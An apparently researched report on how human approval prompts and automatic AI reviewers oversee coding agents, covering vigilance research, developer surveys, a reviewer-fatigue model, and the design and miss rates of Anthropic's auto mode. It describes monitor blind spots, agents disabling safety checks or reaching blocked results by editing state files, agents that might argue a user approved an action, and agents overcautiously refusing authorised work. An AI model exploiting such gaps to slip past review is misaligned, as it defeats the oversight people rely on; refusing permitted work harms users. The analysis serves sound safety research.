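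*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the decision threshold rose by a standardised difference of 1.80, which is very large. Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which could be due to chance. The paper found no significant difference between professionals and novices. But smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

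The mammogram results only partly fit this account. Under the theory's standard assumptions, if the radiologists had changed only their threshold, their false-alarm rate would have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic. It fell only to 20%, and even that drop could be due to chance. Something else about the clinic may therefore have contributed to the extra misses.

Applying these findings to AI agents requires an additional inference, because reading a command differs from searching an image. Caruso and colleagues also found that the threshold rises more when people learn after every answer whether they were right. Approval prompts don't provide this feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on developers. Still, the conditions are similar, since one dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is a rate below 2%. Rarity could also help explain why testers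 did so badly early on, if they started the study expecting prompts to be harmless.

This problem gets worse as agents improve. When an agent proposes fewer dangerous actions, its user has less reason to expect one and is more likely to miss those that remain. The total number of harmful actions may still fall, but the approval prompt gives less protection against each dangerous action the agent proposes.

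### Trust grows while attention is elsewhere

People check an automated system less when it usually works, a tendency known as complacency. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when a person's other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They also concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice or training does not remove it.

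Approval prompts almost guarantee this competition. The main attraction of an agent is that a developer can do something else while it works, so a prompt often arrives in the middle of another task. To answer it carefully, the developer has to recall what the agent was doing, judge the request, and return to the interrupted work, so approving it quickly takes much less effort.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate by checking the remaining requests more carefully. They asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, those who gave more autonomy also approved without close review more often. Developers who rely on agents most therefore seem to get the least protection from approval prompts. These are correlations in a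 survey, and some developers may be more relaxed about everything.

Reviewers may also gradually lose the skills they need. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators practise less as a system does more by itself, so they are less ready when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this now applies to AI agents. A developer who has not deployed software by hand for a year may no longer know what a preliminary check protects against, and so may not object when the agent switches it off.

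Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, whereas with an agent they have to authorise steps in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that developers can't learn the new task. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues give on lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Loss of skill also can't explain why testers got worse within a single session, although it might lower their starting rate.

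### A prompt shows the command, not its effect

Even a rested, suspicious reviewer can judge only what is on the screen. Most approval prompts for coding agents show the command the agent wants to run, but the command's effect depends on things the prompt leaves out, such as the contents of a script or which files match a pattern. For example, a request to build a project looks routine, but the build may run code from any package the project uses.

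Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. The reports covered 13 products and came mostly from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of these reports, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. Among the harmful cases and demonstrated attacks where the report made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

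User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports, in two main ways. In 80, the user had let actions run without approving them individually. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. Some reports belong to both groups.

In the 80 cases, people had stopped using approval prompts, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of them in a session. In the 31 cases, the prompt itself failed, and more attention might not have prevented the failure. In one, OpenAI's Codex had to replace a single word in a file. It asked the user to approve a long line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future, so a user who had not understood the line could exempt later edits from review as well.

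The 105 reports are better evidence of how human review fails than of how often it fails. People rarely file a public report when they refuse a bad command and nothing happens, so the collection leaves out most of the successes and can't give a failure rate. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, using definitions the researchers had developed on 100 reports, and the researchers then reviewed its output.

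Uninformative prompts could explain many early misses in Anthropic's experiment only if the testers didn't understand the commands. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but someone who rarely uses the command line may not recognize a danger that is obvious to a security engineer.

### Knowing the risk does not make people careful

Reminding people to pay attention, as organisations often do after careless approvals, may not help. Mackworth's volunteers did not improve when he urged them to concentrate. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over how they search for rare things, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as hard to reduce.

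Developers who know about the dangers of agents also approve actions without close review. Wu and colleagues asked whether respondents knew of any security or privacy incident, or worrying practice, involving agents. Of those who did, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

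Developers who reviewed code carefully were often less careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing code may make developers feel safer than they are, since a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

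The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so it can't establish that knowing about incidents makes people less careful. But it doesn't support the idea that better-informed workers will read approval prompts.

### What careful review can still do

Despite the experiment's results, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. It had earlier written that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to the automatic reviewer is "arguably a regression". The experiment does not contradict this advice, because it measured how people handle a stream of ordinary prompts, which is a different task from an engineer checking one database migration.

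The mammogram study gives some idea of how much the conditions matter. Radiologists caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory, while the service they came from caught 70% of them in its normal work. The radiologists already had the necessary skill, but used it better when they expected to find cancer. They also raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases. An organisation might accept that false-alarm rate for a few critical changes, but not for every command.

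A developer also knows things that no monitor can find in the command. In the login-bug task, the developer knows whether "clean up the old branches" included those on the shared server, while an automatic reviewer has to infer this from the conversation. The developer may also know that a colleague has unfinished work on one of those branches. This knowledge is most useful against overeager agents and honest mistakes.

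Developers already try to save their attention for such cases. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, which usually holds the operating system on a Windows computer. The interviewee asks the agent why it wants to delete something and carries out justified deletions personally. That stops the harm if the request looks alarming, but it would not catch a harmful command that looks routine.

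Having something concrete to inspect may help reviewers. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact changes to each file, were less likely to approve sensitive actions without close review. This held for four types of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files. The reason may be that careful people both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions closely, but a diff does show a reviewer a result that the command alone does not.

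Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes to files until the user has seen a list of them and agreed to keep them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful side effect. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%), and users had to respond less often.

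A person who reviews such a list can see the commands' effects instead of guessing them, and reviews once per session instead of once per command. The person can still miss a bad change in a long list, and a final review comes too late to prevent some harm, such as a leaked password. YoloFS therefore still prompts the person before an agent opens a sensitive file, showing the file's name and the requested action.

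## Can more approval requests make an agent less safe?

Every approval request uses some of the reviewer's attention. If harmless requests in the morning use it up, the reviewer can miss a dangerous one in the afternoon, so an organisation that asks for more approvals may get less protection. Turan (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

### A reviewer with a limited capacity

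Turan assumes that a reviewer catches every danger up to a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse:

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

- **l** is the load, the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, including the current one.
- **C** is the capacity, the number of requests the reviewer can handle before getting worse.
- **r(l)** is the reliability, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous request at that point.
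- **0.02** is the reliability lost with each request beyond C, or two percentage points.
- **0.2** is the floor. However tired the reviewer gets, reliability never drops below 20%.

The inner "max" keeps the loss at zero until the load exceeds C, and the outer one keeps reliability from falling below 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 100% up to request 25, 98% at request 26, 60% at request 45, and 20% from request 65 onwards.

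Suppose an agent sends 100 requests and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. The chance of catching it is the average reliability over all 100 positions:

- Requests 1 to 25: 25 × 1 = 25
- Requests 26 to 65: 40 × 0.59 = 23.6 (reliability averages 59% as it falls from 98% to 20%)
- Requests 66 to 100: 35 × 0.2 = 7

These add up to 55.6, and dividing by 100 gives a chance of about 56%.

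The organisation could instead put an automatic filter in front of the reviewer. Suppose it escalates 25 of the 100 actions, lets the other 75 run, and has a 90% chance of including the dangerous one. The reviewer has the capacity to check all 25, and so catches the dangerous action if it is among them. The overall chance of catching it is 0.9 × 1 = 90%. The reviewer reads a quarter as many requests, and the chance that the dangerous action gets through falls from 44% to 10%. Even a filter that found only 60% of dangerous actions would do slightly better than sending the reviewer every action.

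In this model, a request makes the reviewer less reliable only on the requests that come after it. If the riskiest requests came first, adding harmless ones at the end would do no damage. But an agent asks for approval whenever its work requires it, so nobody can sort the day's requests by risk in advance.

The filter's large advantage also depends on a rested reviewer catching every dangerous command. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, below even the model's floor. With a reviewer like that, the filter and the person together would catch 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%, of dangerous commands. Reducing the number of requests is therefore not enough, because the reviewer must also be able to judge the ones that remain.

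### What the simulation found

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score. Actions that scored above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate (the share of actions sent to the reviewer) that let the least danger through.

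| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything did worse than escalating at the best rate at all three capacities. Without fatigue, the same filter did best by escalating almost everything, partly because Turan counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times worse than a false alarm.

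The best escalation rates, 64% to 72%, don't apply to ordinary work. Of the 125 actions, 83 (66%) were dangerous, so even a perfect filter would have had to escalate that many. Where one action in a hundred is dangerous, a good filter could escalate far fewer. The results also depend on the order of the actions. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly, full escalation with a capacity of 25 would have let about 52% through instead of 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions came somewhat late in the sequence.

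Turan acknowledges that the central result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and credits earlier research with the idea of a reviewer who tires. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but not that they do.

It is also unclear what counts as a miss. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The three agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Real people might agree more or less, but if they disagree this much, some approvals that a study counts as misses will come from reviewers who were paying attention but accept more risk.

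### What a human study would have to measure

To find the real curve, researchers would have to plant a dangerous request at a random position in each person's session and record how often people refuse it at each position. That would show how good people are at the start, when they begin to get worse, how fast, and whether the decline levels off. Anthropic ran a similar experiment but reported only two refusal rates, one for early in the session and one for late.

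The study would also have to vary the length of breaks, because in Turan's formula the load only goes up, so the reviewer never recovers. It would need long runs of harmless requests, since people miss more of the dangerous ones when those are rare. Several rested people should judge the same requests, so the researchers can separate fatigue from disagreement. The study must also count refusals of harmless requests.

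Reviewers' confidence alone is not enough to judge how well they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent's work on several tasks. They felt about equally confident on every task, but their success at finding defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends also measuring what happens after detection, including how well the person intervenes and restores a safe state.

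Records of real work can't replace such a study. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. They approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Over the same months, approval of human-written changes in the same projects declined, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

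Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation. But the agents received updates during the period, and nobody measured the quality of their code. If the code improved, approving more and commenting less may have been reasonable.

### Remedies from inside and outside the field

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond one session because "oversight degrades the overseer" as reviewers tire and lose skills. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success in training, careless approvals could reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.

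Their position paper contains no experiment showing that this loop occurs. Its practical contribution is a list of remedies, mostly drawn from research on automation and human decision-making. The table shows how far researchers have tested the main remedies on people who oversee agents.

| Remedy | Evidence from agent oversight | Borrowed from |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Approving a plan | Usage data, and an experiment on trust | |
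| Asking at a few chosen points | Tested for time saved, not for dangers caught | Inspection of machinery and railways |
| Prompts that show effects | Tested for dangers caught | |
| Planted test cases | Used to measure reviewers, not to improve them | Medical screening research |
| Rotation and breaks | Proposed only | Research on attention |
| Recording one's own view first | Proposed only | Studies of AI-assisted decisions |
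| A reviewer with no stake in approval | Proposed only | General work on human oversight |

### Fewer and weightier decisions

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but 3% of single actions, which suggests that people engage more with plans. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes joint planning as a way for developers and agents to reach a shared understanding before work starts. Whether joint planning also prevents harm depends on what the plan mentions.

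A plan for the login-bug task would probably mention deleting branches on the shared server, so the developer could object before call 7. The plan would not mention call 10, because the agent decided to switch off the check only after the first deployment failed. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* similarly points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one command. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

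Plan approval therefore works better if the agent has to ask again when it departs from the plan. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 59% of those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked wanted it to check in when it left the original plan, compared with 34% of other respondents. Of all respondents, 65% wanted the agent to stop before changing code that is critical, live or important for security, and 57% wanted it to stop if its instructions were unclear.

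Taking part in planning may not teach people when to trust an agent. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan for everyday tasks such as itineraries and currency transactions, then followed step by step as the agent carried it out. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that this involvement did not help people trust the agent appropriately, which means accepting its correct work and rejecting its mistakes.

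Another option is to stop the agent at a few well-chosen points. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses these points from the chance of an error at each step and the time needed to check, find the error and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these checkpoints than with a single check at the end. Each check took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to review, and 81% preferred the checkpoints.

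This is good evidence that intermediate checks can be convenient, but weak evidence that they are safe. Zhou and colleagues did not compare their checkpoints with approval of every action. In their model, checks take time but the person never misses an error, and the agent can redo any faulty step. Redoing a step doesn't help if it leaked a password. For safety, the checkpoint has to come before any action that can't be undone.

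Giving people fewer decisions may also not make them better at spotting trouble. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

### Prompts that show effects

An approval request can look harmless because the danger lies in what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that describes only the sending gives the user no reason to refuse.

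Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt contained the same information as the third but stated the combined effect in one place, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice data. With that prompt, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

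Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For dangers that depended on a chain of several steps, the two fuller prompts each led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. The volunteers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 85.8% with the last prompt compared with 91.7% with the first.

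Better prompts take longer to read. A typical decision took 33.2 seconds with the statement of effects and 16.3 seconds with the short description. At that rate, 100 requests would take 55 minutes instead of 27, so this remedy is practical only if the organisation also reduces the number of requests. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert, so the study can't show whether people would keep reading after 50 harmless prompts.

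A clearer display can also make people overconfident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, then asked 12 people to check the agent's answers. Participants found errors faster than with the existing display, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A prompt should therefore let people check its claims. Hossain and colleagues' prompt did this by linking each effect to the events behind it.

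Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from an action. This remains a proposal, but it would help a reviewer tell whether an agent is asking to delete the only copy of a branch or one that a colleague has also copied.

### Planted test cases

An organisation can check its reviewers by occasionally showing them a made-up dangerous request that it will never run. Anthropic did this once per session to measure its testers, and the mammogram researchers did much the same with old cancer cases. Mitchell and colleagues propose making these tests routine and responding to a missed one with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining.

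Planted cases could also make reviewers more careful by making dangerous requests less rare, though this has not yet been tested on people who approve agents' actions. Adding one to every 50 requests would still leave dangerous requests rare, and each reviewer would have to handle 500 requests to produce ten results. The tests also take up reviewers' attention, and reviewers may learn to recognise them if they look different from real mistakes.

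Signals that are easier to collect are harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who decide faster while their approval rate stays the same, or who stop asking for more information. But the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were active and still missed defects. Elapsed time can also mislead. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments declined, probably because requests sat in a queue for longer.

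Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such measurement is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse it to judge performance. Reviewers who know what is being measured may also change their behavior to score well, for example by waiting a few seconds before they click "allow".

### Fresh reviewers and independent ones

In Turan's model, rotating four fresh reviewers so that each handles 25 of the 100 requests would catch every danger, compared with 56% for one person who handles them all. This requires three more people. The model also assumes that newcomers know as much as the person they replace, but someone who takes over in the middle of a task may not know what the user authorised.

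Yu and colleagues also recommend rotation, along with rechecking long runs of approvals by one reviewer. Their data give some support for this, because approval rose with the number of agent reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the calendar date. But if the increase reflects justified trust, rotation would discard useful experience. Breaks keep the same person reviewing and helped Mackworth's volunteers, but nobody knows how long a break someone needs after approving an agent's actions.

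Mitchell and colleagues also propose having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't sway them. They acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Recording a judgment also adds effort to every decision, so the method is more suitable for a database migration than for a stream of routine commands.

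Their last remedies concern the reviewer. The person who approves a coding agent's action is usually the developer who wants the task finished, and refusing would delay it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a reviewer who gains nothing from approval, and they want organisations to remove productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues already took a similar step by requiring additional human review for high-risk changes, although the survey did not measure whether this prevented harm.

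An independent reviewer has less reason to approve but usually knows less about the task. For call 7, the organisation could split the decision. The developer would confirm whether "clean up the old branches" included those on the shared server, and whoever is responsible for that server would decide whether the agent may delete them. Each request would take up two people's time, which is practical only if the agent asks for few approvals of this kind.

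## How does an automatic approval check work, and what does it miss?

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code and OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex use an AI model to answer approval prompts. Both companies have published how often their reviewers make mistakes.

### From request to refusal

In auto mode, each tool call goes through a series of steps until one of them determines whether it runs, and most calls never reach the AI reviewer. The order below follows Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, and the description of the two-stage review follows its engineering article from March.

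1. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules. A deny rule refuses the call, and a narrow allow rule, such as one for the project's test command, lets it run.
2. If no rule applies, reading and edits inside the project folder go ahead, apart from edits to certain protected files.
3. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. This is an AI model that answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it doesn't object, the call runs.
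4. If the filter objects, the model goes over the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If the second look also goes against the call, Claude Code refuses it and gives the agent a reason. It also tells the agent to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal.
6. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to decide.

Auto mode suspends any allow rule that is too broad for step 1, such as one that allows every Python program. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would skip the reviewer.

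In the login-bug task, call 7, which deletes remote branches, would reach step 3. Anthropic intends the reviewer to refuse such a deletion because the request was vague and the damage can't be undone.

After a mistaken refusal, the agent usually needs only one retry, since it often finds another way to continue. Step 6 is meant for an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want, and it works only if someone is present to answer. In March, Claude Code shut down an unattended run that reached the limit. According to the November documentation, the refused action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can keep making attempts, and the reviewer has to judge each one correctly.

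### The reviewer's instructions

The reviewer follows a fixed set of instructions, and an organisation can add its own rules. Anthropic tells it to judge what an action would do, regardless of what the command looks like. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script.

The instructions also tell the reviewer to treat anything the agent decides on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and not to read a question like "can we fix this?" as an order. The reviewer first checks the action against a list of things to block, then against a short list of exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for.

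In March, the list of things to block had more than 20 rules. By November, the documentation described more than 40 kinds of blocked action, including several that would cover call 10, such as running a command with an option that disables a safety check. A longer list covers more known dangers, but someone at Anthropic has to think of each one. The reviewer's general instructions are meant to cover dangers that aren't on the list.

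### What the reviewer is allowed to read

The reviewer reads the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool output from the reviewer in case it contains planted instructions. Anthropic also withholds the agent's own comments, because the agent might use them to argue for its action, for instance by claiming the user had already approved it.

This protects the reviewer from persuasion, but it also hides useful facts. If an agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. In the login-bug task, the reviewer wouldn't see the list of branches that call 5 returned, so it couldn't tell how many branches the pattern in call 7 matched.

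When Anthropic also let the reviewer read the agent's comments and the tool output, the reviewer did worse on a set of real overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to influence the reviewer's judgment. When the reviewer read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

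Since then, Anthropic has given the reviewer some of the missing facts without letting it read the agent's account of them. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. Before the agent sends code to a server, the reviewer is also told whether the destination is public or private. This is a sensible compromise, but it supplies only the facts Anthropic anticipated the reviewer would need.

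A separate scanner checks tool output for planted instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. To succeed, an attack therefore has to mislead the agent despite the warning and get it to take an action that looks harmless to a reviewer that hasn't read the attack.

### The second look lets more danger through

Anthropic tested the reviewer in March 2026 on three sets of actions: tool calls by its own employees' agents, real cases of overeager agents, and made-up attempts to send private data to outsiders.

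| Test | First filter alone | Both stages |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 made-up attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only increase the miss rate, because it examines only the calls that the filter flagged. It can release those calls but can't catch anything the filter let through. The published rates imply that it released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught.

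Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls that reach the reviewer, 20 of them dangerous. At the rates for overeager actions, the filter alone would catch about 19 of the 20 and block about 850 harmless calls. Both stages together would catch about 17 and block about 40 harmless calls. Catching two more dangerous calls might justify about 800 more false alarms for an agent with access to a hospital's records, but most developers would probably switch off a check that interfered so often.

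The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from about nine missed actions. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a reviewer to catch. The 6.6% is probably too favourable, because Anthropic tuned the filter on the same 52 actions.

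Counting refusals doesn't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer stops. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 25 reviewed calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

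In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tries a force push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as standing permission.

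This error is hard to remove because people usually tell an agent what they want and leave the method to the agent. A reviewer that required explicit consent for every step would block much of the work that users expect, while one that inferred consent from the goal would allow any step the agent chose to achieve it. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version outweighed its benefits.

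Anthropic's later documentation sets stricter terms for consent. To clear a blocked action, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. Each approval normally covers one action, and the reviewer is designed never to accept approval for some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. These rules should reduce misread approvals, but Anthropic's August article gives no new miss rate for overeager actions.

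### Models do better when permission is explicit

The misread approvals could mean that AI models are bad at judging permission in general, or only when users express it loosely. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested reviewers on cases with explicit evidence. They wrote 50 scenarios, each about a single operation such as a refund, and gave each scenario four versions that differed only in the evidence of permission. The permission was valid in two versions and invalid in the other two, for instance because someone had withdrawn it. A reviewer that always approved or always refused would therefore be wrong half the time.

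Three security experts labelled the 200 versions separately and all agreed on 186 of them. Jing and colleagues then tested eight automatic reviewers on 160 versions. Two made no mistakes, but others did much worse. Qwen3Guard, which was built to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. So an organisation can't assume that a general safety filter will check whether an operation is permitted.

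The two perfect scores show that some current models can apply a clear permission correctly. But Jing and colleagues gave the reviewers a written policy and a record of who had authorised what, and a developer who uses a coding agent rarely provides either. Without them, the same models might still misinterpret an instruction like "clean up the old branches".

Adding a second reviewer can help or do harm, depending on the pair. In a further test with 1,215 requests from published access-control examples, a small model wrongly approved 261 forbidden requests. Requiring a larger model to agree prevented 260 of these errors and blocked only eight more permitted requests. But when Jing and colleagues paired the larger model with GPT-OSS Safeguard, a model designed to apply written policies, the pair made one fewer wrong approval than the larger model alone and refused 171 more permitted requests.

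The study also found that a reviewer can block an action without judging it. In one run, a setup with a small model as reviewer blocked all 80 forbidden operations, but the model had judged only 22 of them to be forbidden. For the other 58, the program couldn't read the model's answer, so it refused the operation to be safe. The same setup completed only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. Claude Code also refuses an action if its reviewer returns no readable verdict. Refusing is safer in these cases, but anyone who measures such a system should count failed reviews separately from real refusals.

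Agents themselves also misjudge which requests are permitted. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 135 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair contained the same request, but the agent should carry it out in only one. The models got both cases right in 5.8% of pairs when they had no information about who had written a document or what the user was allowed to do, and in 49% when they had that information.

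Siu and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a perfect check blocked every unauthorised action. The success rate rose only to 63%, because the models still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised requests, and a check can't make an overcautious agent do what the user has authorised. When the models gave a reason, it was most often that the information was sensitive.

### When the request is ambiguous

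In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to test auto mode. The requests were for work on software systems, such as clearing out old files. Each request made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk unclear. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision on each with the correct answer.

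Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions in Ji and colleagues' test, compared with 17% in Anthropic's. The two results are compatible because a miss rate depends on the dangerous actions in the test as well as on the reviewer. Anthropic's test used 52 actions that someone had already judged to go too far. Ji and colleagues left out the details that would have shown how far the agent was allowed to go, so their test concentrated on cases where the reviewer most often misreads consent. They also say their result reflects a different workload.

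Neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work. An organisation might expect a rate closer to 17% if its staff give precise instructions, but should worry about the higher figure if they write vague ones such as "tidy up the test servers".

Part of the 81.0% comes from actions the reviewer never saw. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) skipped review because they were edits to files in the project folder. The published rates imply that these edits included about 36% of the dangerous actions, so even a perfect reviewer would have missed that share.

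The gap was widest in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing the files where a system records its state. Anthropic exempts edits in the project folder from the check because users can inspect them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. This is reasonable for source code, but restoring an old version of a file doesn't undo what another program did after reading the new one.

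The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it examined. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so its refusals were almost no help in identifying dangerous actions. To tell them apart, the reviewer would need better information from the user or from the system the agent is changing, because making it stricter or more lenient wouldn't solve the problem.

Ji and colleagues published their results in April 2026, before Anthropic added several of the facts and rules described above, so the reviewer may now do better on the actions it examines. But most edits in the project folder still run without review, according to the November documentation.

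### Harm that the command doesn't show

An automatic reviewer, like a person reading an approval prompt, may understand exactly what the user wants but not know what a command will do. In one project, a command that clears out temporary build files may remove only files that the computer can recreate, but in another it may delete the source code.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They ran auto mode with its own rules, but with other companies' models as the agent and the reviewer, so their results are better evidence about the design than about Anthropic's models. They used 682 tasks in which an agent could easily cause a particular harm, and 102 in which they had hidden the harm inside a tool that the user asked the agent to run.

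| Share of tasks that ended in harm | 682 general tasks | 102 tasks with hidden harm |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's reviewer | 10.0% | 6.9% |

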